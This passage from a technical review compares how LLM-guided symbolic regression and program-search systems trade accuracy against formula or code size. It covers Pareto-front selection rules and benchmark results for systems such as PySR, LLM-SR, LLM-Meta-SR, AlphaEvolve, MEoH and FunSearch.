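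On this error scale, always guessing the average gives about 1. Selecting on size as well made the formulas 23% to 51% smaller. The error within the training range rose in every comparison, by as much as 14 times, but it was tiny to begin with. Outside that range, the smaller formulas did better in three of the four comparisons, and they shared more structure with the true formula in all four. Each configuration had only five runs, so the size reductions are more convincing than the smaller differences in error.

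The prompt in every run included a statement that "shorter, elegant equations" were strongly preferred, but without selection on size, the final formulas still averaged 112 to 215 nodes. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, and a current one might follow the instruction better. Still, this is the clearest evidence so far that selecting on size can shorten results when the prompt already includes a request for brevity.

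A search can also use the front to build its prompts. *LLM-PDESR* (2026), which looks for differential equations, includes three formulas from the front in each prompt: the most accurate, the simplest and one in between. Every prompt therefore contains a short formula, whereas FunSearch's prompts can easily contain two long programs.

Language models may also fill in the front faster than random edits do. *LLM-ODE* (2026) reports that its model-guided search had a substantially richer front than PySR in the early steps. It searches for systems of several equations. This makes the final choice harder, because any formula for one equation can be combined with any formula for another. Three equations with ten formulas each give 1,000 possible systems. *LLM-ODE* calculates the front for whole systems only once, at the end, because this takes a lot of computation.

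### Choosing one formula

Someone still has to choose from a front of ten or twenty formulas. The traditional approach is to plot error against complexity and look for the bend, or knee, beyond which extra complexity adds little accuracy.

Some fronts have no clear bend. Rossetti and colleagues plotted fronts for four problems and found that the knee looked like the best choice for only one of them. In the other three, formulas beyond the knee cut the error by several more orders of magnitude. The bend can also depend on the scale of the error axis. Suppose the errors are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 at complexities 5, 10, 15 and 20. The front bends sharply at complexity 10 on a linear axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

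#### PySR's rule

PySR replaces the eye with a number. Each formula on the front gets a score based on the next simpler one:

score = −(change in log loss) / (change in complexity)

*Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) describes this as the slope of the front and cites a 2009 paper by Schmidt and Lipson as an earlier user. By default, the tool first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front, then picks the highest score among the rest. Here is the calculation for a front of five formulas:

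| Complexity | Loss | Score | Loss within 1.5 × 0.047 = 0.0705? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – | No |
| 3 | 1.0 | ln(2.0 / 1.0) / 2 = 0.35 | No |
| 5 | 0.05 | ln(1.0 / 0.05) / 2 = 1.50 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.048 | ln(0.05 / 0.048) / 2 = 0.020 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.047 | ln(0.048 / 0.047) / 4 = 0.005 | Yes |

The rule picks the formula with complexity 5. Going from complexity 3 to 5 cuts the loss by a factor of 20, while the next six nodes cut it by only 6%.

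The cut-off can matter more than the score. Suppose the search also finds a formula with complexity 15 and a loss of 0.01. The limit falls to 0.015, which excludes every other formula, so the rule picks the new one even though its score is only 0.39. PySR's option to use the score without the cut-off would still pick the formula with complexity 5. The default therefore works best when the loss levels off, as it usually does with noisy measurements. On clean computed data, the loss can keep falling as the formula grows, and the default will tend to pick a long formula.

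Scientists who use the tool often add their own conditions. *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025) ranks formulas by score but accepts only those that fit the training data better than the best conventional model. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) draws on 25 separate runs and favours the simpler formula when two fit about equally well. The Lyman alpha study uses the formula with the lowest loss to make predictions and reports the one at the knee in its tables, which seems a sensible way to serve two different purposes.

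#### Description length

Description length puts accuracy and complexity in the same unit. Imagine sending a dataset's outputs to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a formula, followed by a list of corrections for its errors. A better formula makes the corrections shorter, but a longer one takes more space itself. The best formula is the one with the shortest total message:

total bits = bits for the formula + bits for its constants + bits for the errors

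The first term is essentially Halstead volume. If the errors are random and normally distributed, cutting the mean squared error from L₁ to L₂ saves (n/2) × log₂(L₁/L₂) bits, where n is the number of data points.

Each symbol in the same five formulas is one of eight possibilities, so it takes 3 bits to encode, ignoring the bits needed for the constants. With 100 data points, going from complexity 3 to 5 saves 216 bits in encoding the data and adds 6 to the formula. Going from 5 to 11 saves about 4 bits and adds 18, so the formula with complexity 5, which PySR also picks, gives the shortest message. With 10,000 data points, going from 5 to 11 saves 446 bits and still adds only 18, so the longest formula gives the shortest message.

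The main practical difference between the two rules is that PySR's score doesn't depend on the amount of data, while description length requires less improvement per symbol as the data grow. Description length resembles the Bayesian information criterion that GeCCo uses, except that it also penalizes the structure of the formula. Its weakness is that it assumes errors are random. If every formula on the front is slightly wrong in a systematic way, a large dataset will make it worthwhile to keep adding terms to reduce the error.

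#### Held-out error

The last option is to test every formula on the front with data that the search never used. This catches formulas that have fitted noise. It works best if the new data come from outside the range of the data used in the search, since a wrong formula can interpolate very well.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found support for this in *LLM-SRBench*, where language-model systems that recovered the true formula more often also tended to have lower errors outside the training range. However, data used to choose a formula are no longer held out, so an unbiased estimate of its error requires a third set of data.

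Short formulas don't necessarily have the lowest held-out error. Rossetti and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a formula from their final fronts: the lowest training error, the knee, and the lowest complexity. The formulas with the lowest training error also had the lowest errors on new data, both inside and outside the training range. Their benchmark uses clean computed data, so long formulas have little noise to fit. None of the rules was clearly better at picking formulas that resembled the true one.

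A user who wants a short formula from held-out testing has to accept some loss of accuracy, for instance by choosing the simplest formula whose accuracy is within a set margin of the best. *LLM-PDESR* applies a very loose rule of this kind to its fitting error, accepting any formula with up to ten times the lowest error.

### Accuracy and size on the standard benchmark

SRBench, from 2021, is the field's standard benchmark. Of the 252 problems in the original version, 130 have a known true formula and 122 don't, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). Each method could report complexity by its own measure, which made the sizes impossible to compare, so the 2025 paper counted nodes in the simplified formulas instead.

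Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, rebuilt the benchmark with 25 methods, 24 datasets and 30 runs of each method on each dataset. They counted nodes the same way for every method. They didn't simplify the formulas first, because automatic simplification is unreliable and can make a formula longer. *SymbolicArena* (2026) cautions that researchers have done little to check whether small benchmarks like this one still separate good methods from bad ones.

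No method was best on every dataset, and the most accurate method often wasn't the most concise. On one dataset, FFX was the most accurate, while Rils-rols was slightly less accurate but produced a smaller formula. Very short formulas can leave much of the variation in ordinary data unexplained. In *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026), the simplest formulas on the accuracy-complexity front for problems without a known answer had at most 10 nodes and an R² of about 0.56, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

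Half of the new benchmark's datasets come from science, and most of these follow a well-known law. Only one method recovered one of the laws exactly: ITEA found Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and how quickly they pulse. The table shows the formulas on the front that came closest to four of the laws:

| Law | Data points | Closest formula | Nodes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
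| Leavitt's law | 26 | −0.94 log P | 3 | 0.97 |
| Hubble's law | 32 | 0.090 + D | 3 | 0.86 |
| Kepler's third law | 6 | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Newton's law of gravitation | 30 | 0.34m₁ / (0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 16 | 0.90 |

The Kepler formula is short and fits perfectly, but it's wrong. Under Kepler's third law, a planet's year grows as the 1.5 power of its distance from the sun. The formula uses tanh, which levels off, so it implies that all planets beyond a certain distance have years of about the same length. Six data points are too few to rule that out. The formula for gravitation uses only two of the three inputs.

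The benchmark makes these laws somewhat harder to find than they sound because it rescales every variable before the search. A plain power law then needs extra constants to shift and stretch the variables back, which adds nodes to the equation.

Almost none of the methods found a formula that dominated the accepted law. They found longer formulas that fitted better, or shorter ones that fitted worse. Accepted laws therefore tend to sit on or near the Pareto front, which is a good reason to compute it, but the front doesn't show which of its formulas is the law. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) likewise concludes that methods often produce small, accurate models that miss the true equation.

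### Language models that write equations

Language models bring some knowledge of science to the search. They can guess that an oscillator probably has a damping term, for example, where PySR has to stumble on one. Systems differ a lot in how much they care about the size of the result:

| System | What it selects on |
|---|---|
| LLM-SR | Error, then a preference for shorter programs within a group |
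| LaSR | Error plus a complexity penalty, with a front to pick out good examples |
| SR-Scientist | Error alone |
| EvoMO-SR | Non-dominated sorting on error and nodes |
| LLM-PDESR | A front in the prompts, then the simplest formula within ten times the lowest error |

LLM-SR has the model write equation templates as Python functions, and an optimiser fits the constants. It resembles FunSearch in design and similarly favours short programs within a cluster. This preference probably has little effect here because the errors of fitted formulas rarely tie.

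*Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaSR, which builds on PySR. Most of LaSR's edits are ordinary random ones. A language model describes in plain English what formulas that did well have in common, then uses those descriptions to propose some of the new formulas.

LLM-Meta-SR is a different kind of system, because its language model writes selection rules instead of formulas.

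#### Recovery rates

These systems are hard to test because language models have seen textbook equations in training. On 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, Shojaee and colleagues saw a small model's error drop sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests that it was recalling the answers. They therefore built a benchmark of 239 problems that are harder to solve from memory. For 111 of them, they rearranged a known law to solve for a different variable, and for the other 128, they added invented but plausible terms to known equations from four sciences.

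Each system could make 1,000 calls to a language model per problem. GPT-4o judged whether a formula had the same form as the true one, ignoring the values of the constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130. The table shows results for formulas written by GPT-4o mini. "Fitted" means the predictions were within 10% of the true values.

| Problems | LLM-SR recovered | LLM-SR fitted | LaSR recovered | LaSR fitted |
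|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged laws | 31.5% | 39.6% | 6.3% | 50.5% |
| Chemistry | 11.1% | 52.8% | 2.8% | 38.9% |
| Biology | 16.7% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 20.8% |
| Physics | 9.9% | 36.4% | 9.9% | 31.8% |
| Materials science | 20.2% | 88.3% | 28.1% | 72.0% |

LaSR, which selects on complexity, recovered more true laws than LLM-SR only in materials science. On the rearranged laws, it fitted more problems than LLM-SR but recovered far fewer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the complexity penalty, because the two systems have little in common apart from the language model, but it suggests that a good source of candidates matters more than the penalty for finding true laws.

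The gap between fitting the data and recovering the true equation was even wider in later work with agents. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) gave a language model tools for analysing the data and testing formulas, and let it decide how to proceed. The system shows the agent its best earlier formulas and submits the most accurate one at the end, regardless of size. Xia and colleagues tested it on 129 problems with invented terms and used a stricter standard, which required predictions to be within 1% of the true values after the worst 5% were dropped.

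With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the agent met that standard on 63.6% of the problems. LLM-SR met it on 28.2% with the same model, and PySR, which uses no language model, met it on 29.5%. But the agent recovered the exact formula for only 7.0% of the problems, or about 9 of 129, though it fitted about 82. PySR and LLM-SR each recovered 4.7%, or about 6.

EvoMO-SR, which does select on complexity, shows the same gap. On the same problems, it had lower typical errors than LLM-SR in seven of eight comparisons, and outside the training range its errors were 14 to about 2,400 times lower. Rossetti and colleagues still describe its structural match with the true formulas as low, like that of every other method they tested. On the oscillators, selecting on both accuracy and complexity roughly doubled one measure of that match, from about 0.14 to 0.29, where 1 means identical.

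Most of these experiments used small or old language models, so current models could probably recover the correct equation more often. The gap between fitting the data and recovering the correct equation may still persist, because the data can't show which of several equally well-fitting formulas is correct. A better model can use scientific knowledge to choose among them.

### When the shorter formula is the wrong one

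Counting nodes takes no account of what they mean. LLM-SR gave a striking example on the first oscillator problem, where its most accurate formula in 20 runs was:

acceleration = gradient(v, 0.002)

Here v is the list of measured velocities and 0.002 is the time between measurements. The formula subtracts neighbouring velocities and divides by the time between them, which is the definition of acceleration. Its error was about 0.00000000002. The formula doesn't explain what makes the oscillator speed up or slow down, and it can't predict anything without velocity measurements from around the same moment. On the second oscillator, LLM-SR returned formulas like this in 6 of 20 runs.

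A Pareto front makes this problem worse, because such a formula is tiny and accurate and so dominates nearly everything else. The remedy is to control which operations the search may use. PySR's users can give each operator its own complexity score, limit how functions nest, and penalise formulas whose units don't match. Scoring functions like sine as more complex also agrees with what Virgolin and colleagues found when they asked people to work with formulas. But none of these settings can check whether a term makes physical sense.

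The true formula can also be longer than a false one that fits. The real equation for the first oscillator, where x is position and v is velocity, is:

acceleration = 0.8 sin x − 0.5v³ − 0.2x³ − 0.5xv − x cos x

EvoMO-SR's most accurate formula in 20 runs was:

acceleration = 0.0889 cos(2.2528x + 1.5709) − 0.4999xv − 0.4997v³

The two terms with velocity in them are almost exactly right. The three terms that depend only on position have become a single cosine, which follows their sum closely near the centre and then drifts away:

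| Position x | True sum of the three terms | The single cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 1 | −0.067 | −0.069 |
| 2 | −0.040 | +0.087 |

The formula's error was about 2,800 times higher outside the training range than inside it. With even a little measurement noise, data from the middle of the range couldn't distinguish the two formulas, and selecting the shorter of two equal fits would yield the false one. The short formula is easier to read and arguably fine for someone who only needs predictions in that range, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what forces act on the oscillator.

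Engineers face a related choice between formulas for how materials deform. *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) places two classic models of rubber-like materials at the simple end of the front, with complexities of 3 and 5, but selects a formula at the bend, with a complexity of 16. A more accurate formula on the same front failed a standard stability test, which roughly requires that deforming a material further takes more force. Error and node count would not have revealed this failure, because the test concerns the material behavior that the formula predicts. A search's evaluator could include such a test and reject formulas that fail, if someone knows which properties to test for.

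On perfect data, the true formula has no error, so a longer one can't beat it. When the data are noisy, the true formula has some error, which a longer formula can always reduce by fitting the noise. The true formula may still be on the front, but it is no longer at the accurate end. Imai Aldeia and colleagues saw this overfitting with Hubble's law and a similar relation for galaxies, where formulas that fitted better than the accepted law were probably fitting the scatter in the old measurements.

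Noise harms some methods much more than others. In *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement*, several neural-network methods produced longer and less accurate formulas as the noise increased, while the results of the paper's own method hardly changed. SR-Scientist's accuracy also fell significantly with noise, although it remained more accurate than the systems Xia and colleagues compared it with. Nothing in SR-Scientist prevents it from fitting noise with extra terms, because it submits whichever formula has the lowest error on the data it was given.

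## Selecting whole programs on both score and simplicity

A search can apply the same two-objective selection to whole programs. These are harder than formulas because they contain loops and helper functions as well as arithmetic, and there is usually no known right answer to compare them with. LLM-Meta-SR most directly compares program lengths with and without this selection.

### Score and line count in LLM-Meta-SR

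In LLM-Meta-SR, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write selection operators, the rules that choose parents in symbolic regression, as Python functions.

The search scores each operator by running symbolic regression with it on four datasets. Each run evolves 100 formulas for 30 generations on 80% of the data, and the operator's score is the average R² on the remaining 20%. The search keeps 20 operators and lasts 20 generations. In each generation, the model writes 19 new operators by combining pairs of existing ones and one more by varying the highest-scoring one.

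The prompt sets the 30-line limit and shows each parent's line count next to its score. After each generation, the search pools the 20 old operators with the 20 new ones and keeps half of them based on both score and number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments.

An operator loses points for every other operator that dominates it, meaning one that scores at least as high in no more lines. The loss is the similarity between the two programs, from 0 to 1. The search measures similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares tokens, syntax trees and the way data flows through the code. Here is an example with four operators:

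| Operator | Score | Lines | Operators that dominate it (similarity) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 45 | None | 0 |
| B | 0.83 | 60 | A (0.8) | −0.8 |
| C | 0.80 | 90 | A (0.2), B (0.2) | −0.4 |
| D | 0.60 | 12 | None | 0 |

If only three can stay, the search drops B because it is nearly a copy of A, even though B is shorter than C and scores higher. C stays because it may contain an idea that the others lack. D stays despite its poor score because no other operator is as short. The rule keeps unusual programs as well as short ones, and some of the unusual ones are long.

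Short programs that survive selection influence later programs through the prompt. The search picks the first parent at random and the second for doing well on the datasets where the first does badly. Neither choice is based on length, so a short program is as likely as a long one to be the first parent.

### Lengths with and without the control

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without the line limit and without selection on length. The table shows the score and length of the best operator. Both columns exclude the matching of complementary parents so that it doesn't affect the comparison. Some of the prompts included "design advice", a list of properties that a good selection operator should have.

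| Model | Design advice | With length control | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 0.84, 43 lines | 0.84, 80 lines |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 0.85, 50 lines | 0.85, 124 lines |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 0.75, 41 lines | 0.75, 222 lines |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 0.81, 36 lines | 0.80, 211 lines |

**The control made the best operator 46% to 83% shorter, and the score didn't fall in any row.** It also reduced the number of tokens the model wrote, which makes the search cheaper. When Zhang and colleagues produced more of the new operators by mutation, the best operator had 48 lines with the control and 101 without it, and scored 0.82 in both cases.

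The exact savings are uncertain. Each figure in the table is the median of three runs, except for the 222-line operator, which comes from the only run that finished within 24 hours. Lengths also varied a lot between runs (211 ± 122 lines in one case). But the controlled search produced the shorter operator in all five comparisons, and the difference was usually large.

It's harder to tell which part of the control was responsible, because Zhang and colleagues removed the line limit and the selection on length together. They also switched to a survival scheme in which each new generation replaced all of the old one except the best operator, and that change alone could have affected length. In EvoMO-SR, where the prompt asked for short equations in every run, selecting on size still made a large difference, so selecting on length probably contributed here too.

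The design advice complicates the comparison further because it recommends "clear, concise logic". The 80-line and 124-line operators therefore probably came from prompts that asked for simplicity but gave no number. The advice also came with an outline of the function to fill in. Without the advice and the outline, the uncontrolled operators were 1.7 to 2.8 times as long.

Nobody tested whether readers find the shorter operators easier. A difference of 40 lines or more is large enough that they probably would, judging by the reading experiments described earlier. But a line count also rewards dense lines, and the best operator has some. This one, from a loop over subsets of the data, finds the formula with the lowest error on subset `i` and breaks ties by size:

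```python
population[np.lexsort((complexity, subset_mse[:, i]))[0]]
```

A reader has to know that `lexsort` sorts by its last argument first.

The final choice also does not depend on length. LLM-Meta-SR returns the highest-scoring operator from any generation, which helps explain why the winners exceeded the 30-line limit. The population could easily have contained a shorter operator with almost the same score.

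### What the best operator does

Zhang and colleagues named the best operator Omni and compared it with operators designed by people on 116 datasets that the search hadn't used. Counting only significant differences in accuracy, Omni won on more datasets than it lost against every one of them. DALex came closest, with Omni winning on 43 datasets, losing on 13, and showing no clear difference on the other 60. Against DLS, an operator designed to keep formulas small, Omni won on 69 and lost on 10.

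Omni's formulas were slightly larger than those from DLS but smaller than those from AutoLex and CPS, two of the more accurate competing methods. Formula size is separate from the length of Omni's own code, since a short operator can select long formulas and a long operator can select short ones.

Omni chooses parents in pairs. For each of 50 subsets of the training data, it picks the formula with the lowest error on that subset. It then picks a partner that makes different errors, penalizing candidates for their size. Half of the subsets are random, and the other half are consecutive blocks of rows.

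Reading the code revealed a bug in how Omni makes the blocks. It makes 25 blocks of at least seven rows each, so a dataset needs about 175 rows to fill them all. With 80 rows, 13 blocks are empty. Every formula ties on an empty block, and Omni breaks the tie by picking the smallest formula in the population, however inaccurate. The score couldn't reveal this bug during the search because even the smallest of the four datasets had 192 training rows.

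Zhang and colleagues repaired the bug by replacing the empty blocks with random subsets. The repaired version was more accurate on datasets with up to 100 training rows, but its formulas were slightly larger. This repair is a benefit of being able to read the winning program, although the people who found the bug are experts in selection operators and had designed the template that Omni follows.

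Another operator from the same project, Holo, contains clutter that a line count can't detect. It penalises each formula's size and height, multiplied by this factor, where `stage` goes from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end:

```python
(0.4 + 0.6 * stage) / (40 + 60 * stage)
```

The penalty factor is always 0.01 because its numerator is always one hundredth of its denominator, although a comment in the code calls the penalty adaptive and the factor looks as if it should change during the run. The model produced it by blending two parents, one with a factor that rises over the run and one with a factor that falls. Writing `0.01` instead would make the code clearer without changing the number of lines, so selection on line count would not favor the clearer version.

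### The simplest program that is nearly the best

A measure that counts symbols would penalise Holo's redundant arithmetic. Wang and colleagues used such a measure, Halstead effort, as the second objective in AlphaEvolve when they modelled how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors.

The human data came from 411 people who played 300-round games against 15 bots, which either followed fixed patterns or adapted to their opponent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B each played 20 such games against every bot. AlphaEvolve searched separately for a program to describe the humans and each of the four models.

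After every round, the program receives both moves and the reward, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next move. It can have up to ten fitted parameters. Its score is a normalised likelihood, which is roughly the probability it gave to the moves the player made. Guessing at random scores one third.

The best-fitting programs predicted all five kinds of player better than a model adapted from behavioural game theory. They did about as well as a neural network for people and GPT-OSS 120B, and better for the other three. But Wang and colleagues wanted to interpret the programs, so they didn't use the best-fitting ones for that. Every front held many programs with similarly high likelihoods but different amounts of complexity, and they chose from it with a rule they call "simplest-but-best":

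1. Find the highest likelihood that any program achieved.
2. Keep the programs on the front that are less than 0.005 below it.
3. Choose the one with the lowest Halstead effort.

Suppose the programs on a front have likelihoods of 0.450, 0.488, 0.491 and 0.492, in order of increasing effort. The rule selects the second because it is the simplest program that passes the cut-off. PySR's default rule also starts with a cut-off, but then selects the remaining program with the steepest improvement.

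The rule also caps the loss in likelihood. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chosen program scored 0.491, or 0.158 above random guessing, so a loss of 0.005 is about 3% of that improvement. LLM-Meta-SR could have used the same rule to choose its final operator.

#### What the chosen programs describe

All five programs learn which moves have paid off, and all five keep a model of the opponent. They differ in how much detail they store:

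| Player | Value of each move depends on | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Both players' previous moves | How often the opponent plays each move |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Nothing else | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Both players' previous moves | How often each move follows the opponent's last one |
| GPT-5.1 | Both players' previous moves | How often each move follows the opponent's last two |

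A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. A table of which move follows which would soon record that paper comes after rock. The program for people can still learn to beat this bot, because the program's values depend on the previous moves, but its opponent model doesn't help much.

The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, possibly because they modeled their opponents in more detail, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as accounts of what happens inside a person or a language model. They also refitted each program's parameters to the other players' data. The program for people predicted the language models less well than the language models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. This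 supports the claim that people and language models play differently.

The opponent-model explanation is less secure because it depends on the size of a table in one program per player. Wang and colleagues used a language model to list the ideas in each program on the rest of the front for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most programs that fitted well had an opponent model, and nearly all learned the values of moves. But the lists showed only whether a program had an opponent model, not how detailed it was, so another program within 0.005 of the best might have used a larger or smaller table.

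Choosing the program with the lowest Halstead effort doesn't guarantee the simplest model of the player either, because a larger table can add very few symbols to the code. A table with nine entries has the shape `(3, 3)`, and one with 27 has the shape `(3, 3, 3)`.

#### Choosing on evaluation data

Wang and colleagues used the odd-numbered games for the search and set aside the even-numbered ones for the final assessment. However, they also used likelihoods from the even-numbered games to apply the simplest-but-best rule and to choose the best-fitting program from three separate runs, so the scores on those games are not truly held out.

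The reported likelihoods are probably only slightly too high, since the programs are small and the search never used these games. The choice of program is less reliable. When many programs have similar likelihoods, chance can move one across the 0.005 threshold, and a different sample of games might have led to a program with a different opponent model. It would be safer to apply the rule to the search scores and use the even-numbered games only once, at the end.

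#### How simple the programs are

The programs are simple only in comparison with others that fit equally well. The one for GPT-5.1 is about 130 printed lines long, including comments and blank lines. It defines a function, `update_opponent_patterns`, that it never calls, because code a few lines down does the same job directly. Deleting the function would leave every prediction unchanged and almost certainly lower the Halstead effort. The search either never found that version or lost it. A front contains only the best programs that the model wrote, so selecting for simplicity can still leave dead code in the winner.

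Wang and colleagues say that including Halstead effort made the programs easier to interpret, but they report neither a comparison with searches that left it out nor a test with readers. They also told the model in the prompt that its programs would be scored on how understandable they were to other scientists, and they pruned the comments by hand before publishing the code. Halstead effort, the prompt and the pruning could each have made the published code easier to read.

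### Selecting on speed

LLM-Meta-SR borrowed its survival rule from MEoH, a system that evolves heuristics such as bin-packing rules. In *Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier searches neglected complexity and readability. But in their main experiments they optimize solution quality and running time, so MEoH offers only indirect evidence about simple code.

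MEoH measures similarity by how many branches two programs' syntax trees share. It uses the resulting totals to choose parents as well as survivors. In the earlier example, operator A would be about 2.2 times as likely as B to become a parent, because the probability is proportional to e raised to the total.

Yao and colleagues compared MEoH with FunSearch and with EoH, a similar system that selects only on quality. All three used GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the averages for bin packing with 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items:

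| System | Extra bins, bin size as in the search | Time (seconds) | Extra bins, larger bins | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2.24% | 66.2 | 43.62% | 87.4 |
| EoH | 0.56% | 169.8 | 0.11% | 218.3 |
| MEoH | 0.71% | 20.0 | 0.41% | 7.5 |

MEoH's heuristic was much faster than EoH's but used slightly more bins. MEoH also found heuristics with other trade-offs between speed and solution quality. For routes through 100 cities, one came within 0.11% of the best known length in 1.4 seconds, and another came within 3.7% in 0.18 seconds.

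Speed is a poor proxy for legibility, though. The one-line bin-packing rule from earlier always makes five comparisons, while the longer six-case version can stop after one. A fast program may also be long because it handles common cases separately.

Yao and colleagues compared MEoH's rule for choosing survivors with two standard methods, including the non-dominated sorting that EvoMO-SR uses. MEoH's rule produced better fronts for both bin packing and routing. This suggests that selection benefits from considering how similar the programs are, not just their scores. A language model easily produces near-copies, and a population full of them gives it little to combine.

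*Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) criticises MEoH for comparing programs by their syntax trees, which don't reveal when two programs express the same logic differently. For example, the six-case and one-line bin-packing rules always pick the same bin, but their trees have little in common.

This is a particular problem when the second objective is length. A long program that does the same thing as a short one, but in a different style, loses few points and may survive, even though a search for simple code should remove it. LLM-Meta-SR uses CodeBLEU, which may help a little because it also compares how data flows through the code.

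*Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* instead asks a language model to group the best heuristics by meaning and behaviour.

### Archives that keep programs of every length

OpenEvolve has the same kind of archive as AlphaEvolve, in which programs compete only with others that share certain traits. One built-in dimension, "complexity", is the length of the code, and an example configuration divides it into ten levels. Other dimensions, such as how different a program's structure is from the rest, divide the archive further into cells.

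Take an archive with length as its only dimension and levels of 20 lines each. The table compares what it keeps with what is on the Pareto front:

| Program | Lines | Score | On the Pareto front | In the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| Q | 18 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 50 | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| S | 75 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |

R is longer than Q and scores lower, but the archive keeps it because R competes only with programs of 41 to 60 lines. P is the shortest program, but it loses its place to Q because both fall in the first level. Within a level, the archive doesn't discourage bloat. A program could grow from 41 to 60 lines for a tiny gain in score and still replace the shorter version.

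OpenEvolve users can change this by writing their own rule for when a new program replaces the one in a cell. In the documentation's example, the new program replaces the old one when their scores tie. Requiring the new program to be shorter as well would break ties within each cell by length, but ties are rare when scores are continuous.

The archive is most useful at the end of a search. It holds the best program found at each level of length, which is a rough version of the Pareto front. A user could start at the shortest level and work up to the first program whose score is close enough to the best. Taking the highest scorer instead could mean ending up with the longest program in the archive.

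## Skeletons that fix most of the program

With a skeleton, people write the code that reads the input, runs the main procedure and checks the result, and the search fills in one function. This limits which programs can be generated, whereas an archive or a Pareto front only selects among programs the search has already generated.

### FunSearch's greedy skeleton

A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of n digits from 0 to 2. No three different vectors in it may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be for each n. This is a simplified version of FunSearch's skeleton for the problem:

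```python
def solve(n):
    capset = []
    for v in sorted(all_vectors(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if completes_no_triple(v, capset):
            capset.append(v)
    return capset

def priority(v):       # the search may change only this function
    return 0.0
```

The evolved function, `priority`, gives each vector a number. The fixed code goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. This procedure is called greedy because it never removes a vector it has added. The score is the size of the final set.

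The seed gives every vector the same priority, so the code takes them in numerical order. With n = 2, it adds 00 and 01, skips 02 (the three would add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second), adds 10 and 11, and skips the rest. Four is the most possible for n = 2. For larger n, the seed collects exactly the 2ⁿ vectors that contain no 2, which is 256 vectors for n = 8. The largest set known for n = 8 before FunSearch had 496, and FunSearch evolved a `priority` that builds one with 512.

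A poor `priority` function produces a small cap set, but never an invalid one. In slides from 2026, Fawzi, who worked on FunSearch, gives two reasons for using a skeleton. It guarantees a valid result, and the model doesn't have to write the routine code.

The skeleton also restricts `priority`, which has no access to the vectors already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions worked so well, and giving the function this information did not improve their results.

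### What the reader is spared

The set of 512 vectors is 4,096 digits long when written out. Someone who wants to understand it can read the evolved function instead, and doesn't need to check whether the search got the rules right, because people wrote that part.

The saving is larger when the rules are complicated. For one related problem, the skeleton has about 70 lines, including a table of forbidden combinations, while the evolved function has 29. FunSearch also used nearly the same greedy procedure for four mathematical problems, so a reader who understands it once only has to read the new function for each problem. One of these problems is to find the largest set of code words that a noisy channel can't confuse. A function with a five-line body matches the best known sizes for five word lengths, and the largest of those sets has 26,244 words.

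But the fixed code still affects the result, even if nobody has to reread it. This is why the FunSearch team penalised rejected vectors when they evolved the longer but clearer function described at the start. The penalty was a millionth of a point for each vector that ranked above some member of the set but didn't get in. There are 531,441 vectors of that length, so the total penalty was always less than the one point gained by adding a vector, and it could only break ties between sets of the same size.

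### Removing the skeleton

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the skeleton on admissible sets, which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones. The goal was a full-sized symmetric set, with 3,003 vectors of length 15. They ran each version of the system five times and generated up to about 2.5 million programs per run:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
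| One example program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| Same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

They describe the skeleton and the evolving prompts as particularly critical. The success counts are weak evidence for this. Even if the skeleton made no difference, there would be a 22% chance that both successes in the ten runs came from the full system. The full system also found larger sets on average than any other version, which is stronger evidence.

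In the version without a skeleton, programs had to output a complete ordered list of candidate vectors instead of a priority for one vector at a time. Fixed code still went through the list and rejected any vector that broke a rule. A version in which the model also had to write the rules might have done even worse.

**This experiment measured performance, not legibility.** Nobody compared how easy the programs were to read with and without the skeleton.

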